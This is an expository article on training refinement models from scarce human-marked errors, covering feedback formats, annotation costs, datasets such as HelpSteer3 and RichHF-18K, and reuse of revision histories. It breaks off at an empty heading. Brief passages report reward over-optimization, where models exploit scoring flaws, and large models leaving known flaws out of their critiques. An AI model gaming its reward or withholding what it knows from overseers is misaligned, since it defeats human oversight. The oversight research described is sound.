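# Training refinement networks when human-marked errors are scarce

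## What a refinement network is and what it learns from

A refinement network, or refiner, is a machine-learning model that takes a task and a first attempt at it and produces an improved attempt. The first attempt might be a summary, a program, a worked maths solution or the positions of body joints in a photograph. It usually comes from another model. Many refiners also receive feedback, which is any information about what is wrong with the attempt. The most direct training data would be a large set of attempts in which people have marked the errors, each paired with a corrected version. In many fields this is too expensive to collect, so researchers have built substitutes from old corrections, artificial errors and the output of other models.

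### The refiner as a function

A refiner R computes

y1 = R(x, y0, f)

where x is the input, y0 the first attempt, f the feedback and y1 the revised attempt. A complete training example holds all four: (x, y0, f, y1). Suppose x is the question of how long Apollo 11 took to reach the surface of the Moon, and y0 is this answer:

> Apollo 11 left Earth on 16 July 1969. It landed on the Moon on 24 July. The trip out took eight days.

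The landing was on 20 July, and 24 July is when the crew returned to Earth. A useful f points out that the date is wrong. A good y1 replaces 24 July with 20 July, changes eight days to four, and leaves the first sentence unchanged.

The feedback is optional. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, call the task "conditional refinement" when the model gets a critique and "direct refinement" when it gets only the question and the answer. In direct refinement, the model has to find the error as well as fix it.

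Language models produce their outputs by sampling, so the same idea also has a probabilistic form. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, write it as

p(y1 | x) = Σ p0(y0 | x) · pθ(y1 | y0, x, f(y0))

with the sum running over all possible first attempts. Here p0 is the generator, which makes the first attempt, and pθ is the corrector, their word for the refiner. Nobody can compute that sum, so in practice the generator produces one attempt and the corrector revises it, several times if needed. Because the two parts are separate, a developer can train the corrector without touching the generator. On grade-school mathematics problems, a generator with 1.3 billion parameters solved 8.6%, and adding a corrector of the same size raised that to 21.3%, with no explicit feedback at all.

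Revising well is a different skill from getting things right the first time, so a model's first-attempt score is a poor guide to how it will do as a refiner. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared models given five independent tries at a task with the same models given five tries in a row and feedback after each failure. On HumanEval Pro, a programming benchmark, the best and worst of four models were 10.8 percentage points apart with independent tries and 51.7 points apart with feedback. On AdvancedIF, which tests how well models follow complicated instructions, the gap shrank from 33.3 points with independent tries to 6.7 with feedback.

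### Detecting, describing and repairing

Getting from the wrong Apollo answer to the right one involves three jobs. Something has to notice that the second sentence is false, describe the problem, and then rewrite the text. Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, gave each job to a separate model, for the task of making summaries agree with their source documents. Their method runs as follows:

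1. A detector checks each sentence of the summary against the document and outputs yes or no. If it flags nothing, the summary stays as it is.
2. For each flagged sentence, a critic writes down which words are wrong, why they are wrong and what would fix them. (A critic is any model that produces feedback on an attempt.)
3. The refiner receives all the critiques together and edits the whole summary, with an instruction to change as little as possible.

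Without the last instruction, a refiner could raise a summary's factual consistency score by deleting most of the summary. Wadhwa and colleagues ask for both a higher score and a result that keeps most of the original content, style and structure.

Whether a separate detector helps seems to depend on how strong the models are. With fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, as critic and refiner, the three-stage method improved 17% of the summaries in one of the two test sets. Rewriting without a detector or critique improved 11%. With only the detector removed, so that the critic had to identify the wrong sentences, the method improved 1%. With the much stronger GPT-4 in both roles, the full method improved 21% and the version without a detector improved 25%, so the detector gave no clear benefit.

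At the other extreme, *Self-Refine* (2023) has a single language model write the attempt, criticise it and revise it, with no extra training. Saunders and colleagues sit in between, training one model on all the jobs with human demonstrations of each. A survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that critics trained for the purpose consistently do better than a model reused as its own critic. It also points out that self-criticism, however it is prompted, cannot supply a fact missing from the model's knowledge. A model that has learned the wrong date for the Apollo 11 landing, 24 July, will probably find no error in the answer above.

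### The forms feedback takes

People can record feedback on the same mistake in very different forms. For the two visual forms in the table below, the example answer is a drawn timeline with a marker for the landing.

| Form | Feedback on the Apollo 11 answer | What the refiner still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Marked span | Characters 64 to 70, "24 July", with the label "wrong date" | The right date, and its effect on the last sentence |
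| Faulty step | Sentence 2 of 3 | Which part of the sentence is wrong, and everything above |
| Region of an image | A box around the landing marker | Where the marker belongs |
| Click | One point on the landing marker | How much of the drawing is wrong, and where the marker belongs |
| Written critique | "24 July is the return to Earth. The landing was on 20 July." | That eight days must become four |
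| Edit | "24 July" becomes "20 July"; "eight" becomes "four" | Nothing for this answer, though the reason for the change is missing |

A human-marked error is an error that a person has located in an output, with or without an explanation or a correction. Synthetic feedback is the same kind of information produced by a rule, a simulation or a model.

An edit is the most complete of these forms because it contains y1, and comparing the two texts shows where the change was made. The annotation tool behind *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), a benchmark of errors in academic writing, stores each span as a start character, an end character, the text between them and an error label. But the annotators often chose different boundaries for the same problem, and sometimes one marked nothing where the others had marked an error. In the Apollo answer, one person might mark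 only the date and another the whole sentence, and both would be right.

### Why a preference label carries less information

Much of the human feedback that developers have collected consists instead of preference labels, in which a person compares two outputs and records which is better. If someone prefers a second Apollo answer to the one above, the label doesn't show whether they chose it because of the date or because it was shorter or more pleasant to read.

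A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for a preference label or a pass/fail reward. The Apollo answer has 22 words, so it contains 22 × 23 / 2 = 253 possible spans of consecutive words. Picking out one of them carries up to log2(253), or about 8 bits, not counting any explanation. This is an upper limit because some spans are much more likely to be wrong than others and annotators disagree about boundaries.

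Numerical scores have the same weakness. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, gives the example of a Portuguese sentence that praises Portuguese food as the best in the world, but whose translation calls it the worst. The translation's score is 0.7, which doesn't show that the meaning was reversed. Marked errors do show this, because "worst" is marked as a major accuracy error. "Are" is also marked, as a minor fluency error.

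*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025) tested whether the extra information helps in training. Annotators compared pairs of long answers from a small Llama model and marked the passages they disliked, on average 4.7 per answer. The model then rewrote those passages one at a time, and each before-and-after pair became a training example. Human judges gave the resulting model an Elo rating (a score computed from head-to-head comparisons) of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary preference labels. A version cut down to the same number of pairs still reached 1620, so the number of examples does not explain the gap. The test used only 40 prompts, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 4 to 247 points, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the method helped, but not by how much. Comparing and marking took annotators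 only 9% longer than comparing alone, since they had to read both answers carefully either way.

### Three ways of training

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies inputs with the desired outputs and adjusts the model's weights to make those outputs more probable. For a refiner, the input is (x, y0, f) and the desired output is y1. But most of y1 is usually identical to y0, so a model can do quite well on the training objective by copying y0. The editing model in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) returned about 30% of responses unchanged after fine-tuning, even when the feedback identified clear problems.

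A reward model scores the quality of an output. Developers usually train one on preference labels, so that the preferred output in each pair gets the higher score. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) uses more detailed labels that mark, for example, which sentence is false, to train reward models that score each segment of a text separately.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that score well. It doesn't need a person to provide y1, only a way to score attempts, such as a reward model or an automatic test. Training against a reward model helps at first, but *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) notes that it eventually leads to over-optimization, where the model exploits flaws in the scoring and people stop liking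 the results.

Training a model to refine answers doesn't automatically improve its first attempts. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two rounds, an attempt and then a revision after feedback, improved the revision but did little for the first attempt. This is fine if the goal is a refiner, but getting better first answers requires an extra step that transfers the improvement to the first attempt.

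### Natural errors, inserted errors and on-policy data

Errors in the training data can be natural or inserted. A natural error is one a model makes by itself while attempting the task. For example, a model might plausibly date the Moon landing to 24 July, the day the crew returned to Earth. An inserted error is one that somebody deliberately adds to a correct output, for instance by changing 20 July to 3 March. The location and correction of an inserted error are known from the start, but it may not resemble the mistakes the refiner will have to fix later. In their experiments with human evaluators, Saunders and colleagues used both natural flaws in summaries and flaws that people had deliberately written in to mislead.

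Natural errors also go out of date. Data is on-policy when the current version of the model being trained produced it. As training proceeds, the model stops making some mistakes and starts making others, so a collection of its old errors describes it less and less well. Saunders and colleagues dealt with this by working in rounds. They trained a model, had people write critiques of its latest answers, trained again on everything collected so far, and repeated. Each round needs new human work, so human-marked data is especially expensive to keep on-policy.

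### From body poses to written feedback

Refiners appeared in computer vision before they became common for language. In *Learning to Refine Human Pose Estimation*, Fieraru, Khoreva and colleagues (2018) trained a network that takes a photograph and an estimate of a person's joint positions and outputs a corrected estimate.

An early step for language models was to train on written comments. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote feedback on 100 summaries of Reddit posts. They reported that the resulting model's summaries matched human-written ones, winning 51% of comparisons. Their larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), did not reproduce this result. With 100 comments from hired annotators, the trained model did worse than the existing model that had written the first drafts. The researchers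 suspect that the feedback explains the difference, because in 2022 they had written it themselves and it often described what the new summary should contain.

In the 2023 method, a model writes a summary of a post, and a person describes the summary's most important shortcoming. A language model then writes five revisions using that comment, and a model judge (a language model used to evaluate outputs) picks the one that best takes the comment into account. The developers then fine-tune a model to produce the chosen revision directly from the post. This model is not given the first summary or the comment, so it learns to summarise better, and the refiner is used only to produce its training data. In principle the first summaries are on-policy, but in the experiment they came from a different version of GPT-3 than the one being trained, because OpenAI did not allow fine-tuning of the version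 that wrote them.

With 5,000 comments, evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. Fine-tuning directly on human-written summaries gave 28.9%, a difference not much larger than the margin of error. A reward model trained on preference labels and used to pick the best of 64 summaries beat every fine-tuned model. Combining the two methods raised the figure to 50.8%.

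Scheurer and colleagues also tested how much the comments contributed. Revisions fixed the main complaint 49.6% of the time with the comment and 30.8% without it. The comment made much less difference to overall quality. Evaluators preferred the revision to the first summary in 63.9% of cases with the comment and 59.4% without it. In a separate test that required removing specified words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.2%.

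Models have become far better at acting on feedback since then. By 2025, Wang and colleagues were training dedicated feedback and edit models for general questions. Yen and colleagues report that on RefineBench, a test of revision from the same year, targeted feedback takes frontier models close to the maximum score, while self-refinement yields little improvement. For strong models, getting good feedback is therefore now harder than acting on it.

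### Why oversight research needs models that find errors

This also matters for AI safety, because training from human feedback assumes that people can tell good outputs from bad ones. When people can't, training on their approval can reward answers that only look right. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), from OpenAI, argues that even experienced experts will soon be unable to judge outputs reliably. Scalable oversight research tries to solve this by training models to help people check other models' work, on the assumption that confirming an error someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. There is some evidence for this assumption. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. The same study found signs that large models still have relevant knowledge about an answer's flaws that they leave out of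 their critiques, so human judges don't benefit from it.

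## What it costs to have people mark errors

Anyone planning to train a refiner on human-marked errors can estimate the bill from six numbers:

cost = V × (N × a × m/60 × w) / s

N is the number of usable examples the developer needs, and s is the share of items that yield one. For each item, a is the number of annotators who look at it, m is the number of minutes each of them spends on it, and w is their hourly pay. V is the number of times the developer repeats the collection because the model has changed.

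In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique of one piece of code. At that speed, 10,000 critiques take 8,333 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. The median advertised pay for this kind of coding work was $60 an hour on 5 December 2026, according to *AI Training Coding Jobs*, a page of open roles on the job board AITraining.jobs. The critiques would therefore cost about $500,000, assuming one annotator per item, no waste and no repeats. The lower rows of this table drop those assumptions one at a time, using round numbers for illustration.

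| Plan for 10,000 usable critiques | Hours | Cost at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator per item, everything kept, collected once | 8,333 | $0.5 million |
| Three annotators per item | 25,000 | $1.5 million |
| Three annotators, half the items kept | 50,000 | $3 million |
| The same, repeated once for a newer model | 100,000 | $6 million |

The real totals would probably be somewhat higher, because a few very slow reviews pull the average time above the median.

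### What experts charge

The hourly rate alone can change the estimate by a factor of four. AITraining.jobs gives a typical range of $35 to $140 for coding work, so the 8,333 hours would cost between $290,000 and $1.2 million. Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI models, offers $70 to $150 an hour in its listing *Technical Expert*, for software engineers whose tasks include grading model-written code. The company claims an average of $86 an hour across all its fields, according to Angelo (2026) in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*.

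Other professions can cost much more. In October 2026 recruiters were offering up to $120 an hour to software engineers, $170 to condensed matter physicists and $400 to civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. But pay can vary as much by platform as by profession. In early December 2026 the median rates that different platforms advertised ranged from $30 to $110 an hour for software, from $20 to $141 for law, and from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. The rates differ partly because the platforms hire in different countries.

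These are rates advertised to workers. The developer also pays the platform's fee, and its own staff have to write instructions, test applicants and check the results.

### Time and expertise

Marking errors can be inexpensive. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* introduced QA-Feedback, a set of short model-written answers to factual questions. Workers marked each error, labelled its type and wrote a corrected version of the answer, which together make a complete training example for a refiner. They took about six minutes per answer and were paid $1.65, or $16.50 an hour. At that rate, the roughly 3,350 answers would have cost about $5,500.

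By comparison, a code critique that takes 50 minutes at $60 an hour costs $50. That is 30 times as much, because the work takes about eight times as long and the hourly pay is 3.6 times as high.

The QA-Feedback workers could mark errors quickly because the researchers gave them the passages containing the relevant facts, along with a reference answer from an older dataset, whose creators spent about 15 minutes on each answer. The researchers note that the reference answer isn't strictly necessary for marking errors. But a developer who can't supply the passages has to pay people to look up the facts.

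Hiring people with the right expertise is harder than paying for more hours of work. OpenAI's contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, but *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* found that they sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required, such as familiarity with a particular software library. Even for the simpler QA-Feedback task, researchers manually reviewed about 70 trial submissions to select 15 workers.

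Long outputs make both problems worse. When building HelpSteer3, their large collection of comments and edits, Wang and colleagues excluded prompts that called for responses of more than 2,000 words because their contracts with the annotation companies did not cover the extra effort. Such data therefore gives a refiner no examples of corrections to very long documents.

### Disagreement between annotators

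Two workers independently marked 300 of the QA-Feedback answers. They rarely chose exactly the same span, but they agreed much more often on whether a given piece of text contained an error at all:

| Question for the annotator | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is this part of the sentence irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent? | 83% |
| Does this sentence contain a wrong or unverifiable fact? | 92% |
| Is the answer complete? | 85% |

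These percentages include some agreement that would happen by chance. Workers judged 75% of the answers incomplete, and two people who guessed "incomplete" at random 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of the answers. Agreement of 85% is still well above that. To address the boundary problem, the researchers trained their reward models on whole sentences and parts of sentences instead of exact spans.

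The same workers also said which of two answers they preferred. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* reports that they agreed more on every type of marked error than on these preferences, and attributes the difference to the more concrete definitions of the error types. This is plausible, since two people can agree that a date is false but disagree about whether that is worse than a missing detail. But workers could also call a comparison a tie, and three options leave more room for disagreement than two, so the format may explain some of the gap.

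People took about six minutes per question to mark the errors in one answer, about the same time they took to compare four answers and produce six preference labels. Although marking covered fewer answers in that time, the model trained on marked errors did better on all three types of error.

The usual remedy for disagreement among annotators is to hire more of them, which raises *a* in the formula and often lowers *s*. Wang and colleagues assigned three to five people to each task and kept the three comments that agreed best. When five people commented, 40% of the comments NVIDIA paid for went unused.

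### Rare errors and missed errors

A good model makes few serious mistakes, so annotators spend most of their time reading outputs with nothing important to mark. This was one of OpenAI's reasons for paying contractors to insert bugs into code. If one answer in 20 contains a serious bug, finding 10,000 such answers means reviewing 200,000, which costs $10 million at $50 a review.

Errors are easier to find in images from weaker models. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, estimated that only about 10% of the images in a public collection were free of visible defects such as distorted hands, so most images an annotator opened were worth marking. As a generator improves, annotators must check more images to find each natural error, so each one costs more even if pay and working speed stay the same.

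People also overlook errors, so an output that one annotator marked as correct may still contain them. OpenAI ran its critic model on ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless", then had people review those in which the critic claimed to find a problem. In 24% of these, reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second annotator checked "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first group contained only answers the critic had flagged.

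A missed error harms a refiner more than a lost example does. If an annotator corrects one mistake and overlooks another, the training target still contains the second mistake, and the refiner learns to leave it uncorrected.

Extra annotators find more errors only if the developer combines their marks in the right way. Suppose each annotator independently catches half the errors. Three annotators together catch 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% if the developer accepts every mark, but only 50% if two of the three must agree. The majority vote reduces false alarms here but finds no more real errors than a single annotator would. In practice, people tend to miss the same difficult errors, so 87.5% is optimistic.

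### Marks that go stale

The prompts in HelpSteer3 come from conversations between people and chatbots before April 2023 and April 2024. Wang and colleagues warn that users have since begun making more complex requests because models can do more. The responses are also dated, since they come from models that were popular when annotation began, including some with only 2 billion parameters, and current models make different mistakes.

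This is a reason to expect old marks to lose value, but it doesn't show how much. Some evidence suggests that marks made on one model's output can still help train another. Liang and colleagues collected marks on images from variants of Stable Diffusion, then used them to improve Muse, an image generator with a different design. OpenAI collected critique data for several months while its models changed, and merged all of it into one training set. Setting V to 2 in the formula is therefore pessimistic if some of the old data still helps.

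### How the domains differ

| | Code | Short factual answers | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the annotator produces | A written critique attached to quoted lines | Marked spans with error types, and a corrected answer | Points on the image and marked words in the prompt |
| How common errors are | Many answers contain no severe bug | 75% of answers lack some information | About 90% of images have a visible defect |
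| What makes the work difficult | Knowing the software involved | Agreeing where an error begins and ends | Marking something that should be in the picture but isn't |

For medical images and translation, pay rates allow at least a rough comparison. At the rates in the AITraining.jobs comparison, the $50 paid for one code critique would buy between 17 and 81 minutes of work from someone with medical or nursing expertise. A hospital specialist examining a scan slice by slice could spend 17 minutes on a single patient.

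Language work can be far cheaper. Angelo found Mercor offering bilingual experts as little as $10 an hour. The HelpSteer3 annotators who worked on non-English responses also wrote shorter comments than those who worked on code, averaging 339 characters against 519. Wang and colleagues think this is because the prompts were more straightforward and seldom needed much fact-checking. Translators of contracts or medical records would cost more because they need to know the subject as well as both languages.

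### HelpSteer3, a case where people did the work

NVIDIA, the chip maker, paid for human feedback and corrections on a large scale. Wang and colleagues wanted to train two models, one to comment on a response and another to edit the response using the comments. They recruited over 7,000 annotators from more than 80 countries through two companies. The collection went as follows:

1. The researchers took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and had various open models write two responses to each.
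2. Three to five annotators wrote a comment of 2 to 10 sentences on each response, starting with a verdict on how helpful it was. They could check facts online but could not use language models.
3. The researchers kept the three comments that agreed best. If even these disagreed widely, they dropped the response.
4. Different annotators edited the response to follow the comments, and summarised their changes.
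5. A language model compared each summary with the comments, and the researchers removed any comment that the editor had apparently ignored.

NVIDIA collected comments on 81,642 responses but usable edits for only 14,461, or 18%. Most of this gap may be deliberate, because the researchers didn't send a response for editing if most annotators had called it perfectly helpful, since it had nothing to fix, or not helpful, since it needed rewriting from scratch. But someone had to read and comment on all of those responses before the researchers could exclude them. NVIDIA retained about 17 comments for every usable edit. If each comment took five minutes, which is only a guess, the retained comments alone took more than 20,000 hours.

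Many of the early edits were poor, with editors often disregarding the comments and changing what they thought needed changing. The researchers inspected these disagreements and found that the commenters were right much more often. They blame the incentives, because an editor who accepts that a response has a major problem has to fix it, while a commenter only has to mention it. The poor edits also shortened responses by an average of 122 characters, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. NVIDIA had the tasks with poor edits redone.

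The poor edits later helped fix a problem with the fine-tuned edit model, which left 30% of responses unchanged. The researchers trained a reward model on comparisons built from 3,274 responses, in which a good edit beat either a poor edit or an unchanged copy. Reinforcement learning against this reward model stopped the copying. Overall quality improved only slightly, with the score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rising from 86.4 to 87.0.

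The table shows what the trained models added to Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a strong open model at the time. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of easier requests.

| System | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| With the trained feedback and edit models | 87.0 | 62.8 |
| With the untrained model criticising and editing its own response | 84.6 | 64.6 |
| With an edit model trained without any comments | 84.5 | 67.4 |

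The trained pair scored highest on hard requests, but each score has a margin of about 1.5 points, and the intervals for 85.0 and 87.0 overlap. The gain was much clearer for a weaker starting model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 74.8. On easy requests, both systems that used no human comments did better.

The system also improved with more computing power. With eight first attempts per request and 16 useful comments on each, it reached 91.0. Generating 16 responses and letting the same reward model choose the best gave 88.5 for a similar amount of generated text. A better selection model then raised the 91.0 to 92.7. In a small test, human judges rated the scaled-up system's response better in 16 cases, worse in 7 and about the same in 21. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so this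 test only weakly supports the benchmark result.

NVIDIA got more use from the data by training other models on the full system's answers to about 22,600 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B trained this way scored 88.8 on Arena Hard, without needing comments or edits when in use. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 18.3 to 55.5.

The instructions asked annotators to assess how helpful a response was overall, so the feedback model learned to write a lot of general description and praise. The researchers estimate that only about two of the ten comments it wrote for a typical edit were actionable. They got more actionable comments by generating extra ones and ranking them by how many words like "however" and "lack" they contained. Asking annotators specifically for errors might have avoided the problem.

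The results also don't show that the comments had to come from people, because the researchers compared their feedback model with an untrained model criticising itself, not with a critic trained on synthetic feedback.

### RichHF-18K, marked regions in images

For their dataset, RichHF-18K, Liang and colleagues had three annotators examine each of about 18,000 generated images. The annotators clicked on any part of the image that was implausible or didn't match the prompt, then marked the words of the prompt that the image didn't match. They also gave each image four scores from 1 to 5.

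Annotators clicked instead of drawing outlines, and each click counted as a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height, which covers less than 1% of a square image. The researchers averaged the three annotators' discs into a heatmap, so areas that all three had marked got high values. They took a majority vote on the words.

The annotators agreed fairly well on the scores, with all three within one point of each other for about 85% of images. Mismatches with the prompt were harder to mark. If the prompt mentions a dog and the picture has none, annotators have no obvious place to click. The researchers suspect that the resulting noise in the marks is why their model, trained to predict those marks, did worse on mismatches than on implausible regions. It found only about a third of the prompt words that people had marked.

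The predicted marks can also guide a refiner. Liang and colleagues turned the predicted implausible regions into masks and had Muse redraw only those parts of the image. They show examples in which this removed the defects. Their main human evaluation instead compared the original Muse with a version fine-tuned on images with high predicted plausibility scores. Judges preferred the fine-tuned model's images in 52% of comparisons and the original's in 17%. That result supports collecting scores, but doesn't show whether marking regions was worth the extra work.

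### Choosing a substitute

Paying people to mark errors may be the simplest option when outputs are short and people can check them against evidence they already have. QA-Feedback cost only a few thousand dollars. A substitute is easier to justify when the outputs are long, the annotators have to be experts, or the model seldom makes serious mistakes.

The possible substitutes depend mainly on the data a developer already has. A developer who fits several rows of the table can combine the methods, and would normally start with the highest row that applies. A developer with the correct answer for each input can also insert errors into those answers.

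| What the developer has | Example | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Existing corrections | The edit history of a document | Use the old version as the first attempt and the new version as the target |
| Correct outputs | Working programs | Insert errors, and use the original as the target |
| The correct answer for each input | Scans with the true outline of each tumour | Have the model attempt the task, then simulate a user who points out where the attempt differs from the answer |
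| Only a checkable final answer | Maths problems with a known result | Use rollout labelling: sample many continuations from each step, and look for the step after which few of them reach the right result |
| None of these | Essays or research plans | Have a model write the critiques, and use people to check a sample |

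## Reusing corrections people have already made

People correct each other's work for reasons unrelated to AI, and the software they use often keeps both versions. From these records, a developer can get y0 and y1 with little effort, and sometimes f as well. The hard part is finding the real corrections, because many edits serve some other purpose.

### From a revision history to a training example

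*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, describes three basic steps for extracting edits: split both versions of a text into units such as sentences, match each old unit to its new version, and find the words that differ. To train a refiner, the developer must also discard edits that don't fix an error and attach any comment that explains an edit.

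Faltings, Galley and colleagues (2020), in *Text Editing by Command*, extracted nearly 12 million edits from English Wikipedia, where editors can leave a short comment with each change:

1. They kept revisions that had a comment and affected only one section of an article.
2. They removed the formatting code and split both versions into sentences.
3. They compared each changed sentence with nearby sentences in the other version, and paired those that shared enough wording.
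4. They dropped revisions with more than one changed sentence, because the comment might describe only one of the changes.

One of the resulting edits concerns a music executive:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| x | The surrounding article, plus web search results as reference material |
| y0 | "Mottola was hired by Sony Music […] by its controversial President Walter Yentlkoff" |
| f | "fixed spelling for Walter Yetnikoff" |
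| y1 | The same sentence with "Yetnikoff" |

A word-by-word comparison finds one deletion and one insertion. The correction is real but has two weaknesses as training data. The editor's comment describes the fix, so it contains the right spelling and the refiner only has to copy it. The editor also left the clumsy "hired by Sony Music … by its controversial President" in y1.

Comments can also mislead. Another one in the dataset reads "corrected tense for decedent", but the editor changed "serves" to "served" apparently because the man had died, so the old sentence was probably right when written.

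Editors' comments still help. Faltings and colleagues trained a model that reproduced the editor's exact sentence in 30% of test cases with the comment and 20% without it.

If a record has no comment, a model can write one. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) uses a language model to compare the first version of a code change with the version that developers finally accepted, then write synthetic review comments that explain the human correction.

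### What each source misses

A record contains only errors that somebody noticed and thought worth fixing. The gaps in this table are inferred mainly from how people create the records, not from measurements.

| Source | What it provides | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Language-learner sites | A learner's sentence and a correction | False facts and bad reasoning, since correctors look at the language |
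| Wiki revisions | Two versions of an article, often with a short comment | Failures to answer a question or follow instructions, and mistakes in articles few people read |
| Code commits and reviews | Code before and after a change, sometimes with a bug report or a reviewer's comment | Bugs the programmer fixed before sharing the code, and bugs nobody has found |
| Forum replies | An answer and an objection, often without a corrected answer | Errors that take a long time to check |
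| Translators' post-edits | A machine translation and a translator's corrected version | Awkward but understandable wording that a translator in a hurry leaves alone |
| Edits inside products | A model's draft and the user's final version | Errors the user overlooked, and drafts so bad that the user discarded them |

The errors in the last two rows come from a model, but most of those in the other rows come from people, who make different mistakes. A language learner may write "discuss about", which a current language model would rarely do, but the learner is unlikely to invent a citation. It is unclear how much this mismatch harms training, though *Corpora Generation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Lichtarge, Alberti and colleagues, 2019) offers a hint. On a test of learners' errors, a model trained on artificial errors that resembled the learners' own did better than one trained on a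 larger mixture.

### Edits that aren't corrections

Lichtarge and colleagues also trained on Wikipedia revisions with very little filtering, although they note that the vast majority of the edits don't correct grammar. To stop heavily edited articles from dominating, they took only log1.5(n) pairs from an article with n revisions, or about 17 from an article with 1,000. They still had 4.1 billion words, compared with 25 million in the public version of Lang-8, a collection of corrections from a language-learning site.

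| Training data | Score on CoNLL-2014, a grammar correction test |
|---|---|
| Lang-8 only | 31.7 |
| Wikipedia revisions only | 47.7 |
| Wikipedia revisions, then Lang-8 | 56.1 |

A large, noisy collection can therefore be useful if developers then train on a cleaner one. The gain would probably be smaller today, because they now start from models that already write good English.

Code needs heavier filtering. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16.4 million pull requests (proposed code changes) and kept 18.6%. Of the original 16.4 million, 38% changed no core source code, 25% seemed to come from bots, and 24.5% had not been accepted. The researchers attached any linked bug report, then applied each extracted edit to the old code and discarded the example if the result didn't exactly match the new code.

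A 32-billion-parameter model was trained on about 2 million of these pull-request changes, then on a smaller set of repair tasks. It solved 12.3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, than the standard instruction-tuned version. The repair tasks came from other datasets, so the pull-request changes don't account for the whole gain. Pull requests also often add features, so this data teaches general editing as well as correction.

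In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) inspected 383 examples from a widely used code review dataset and judged 184, or 48%, unsuitable for training a model to write reviews. In 98 cases the comment didn't ask for a change, in 61 it depended on information outside the code shown, and in 25 its meaning was unclear. Filtering with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini worked only somewhat better than chance. Current models would probably filter better, but they can't restore information that the example lacks.

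Another option is to rewrite the comments. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025), a language model removed irrelevant comments and reworded the rest to be clearer and more polite. Fine-tuning on the edited comments improved a code refinement score by 22% over fine-tuning on the originals.

### Corrections that use information the model lacks

Edits made inside a product are attractive training data because an expert is correcting the very model the developer wants to improve, but the expert may know things that the model was never told. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (*Actionable Feedback*, 2026) studied 30,000 patient visits in which clinicians had edited notes drafted by a commercial AI product. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support, such as a test result the clinician had seen elsewhere.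 A model trained on such edits can learn to make up test results.

The researchers tested this with simulated edits to hospital summaries, because the real edits are private. GPT-5.5 edited drafts from three small models to match clinicians' summaries. After training on these edits, one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5 for accuracy.

To fix this, they split each edited summary into individual changes, had GPT-5.5 check each one against the patient's earlier notes, and undid only the unsupported ones. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, the notes supported the original model's summary better than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on the filtered edits did as well as the original or better in nine. Ten patients is a small test, but automatic measures also showed that filtering prevented most of the damage.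 These experiments trained models to write first drafts, but training a refiner on the same pairs would also reward it for inventing facts.

Users also tend to stop editing once a draft is good enough. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a single edit can provide three training signals: the final version is a target to imitate, it is preferable to the draft, and the amount of editing measures how bad the draft was. If the user fixed only half the problems, the final version is a poor target but still better than the draft. In tests with simulated users, the researchers trained several models on these signals, then favoured whichever one needed the least editing in use, which worked better than relying on a single signal.

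### Errors left in the corrected version

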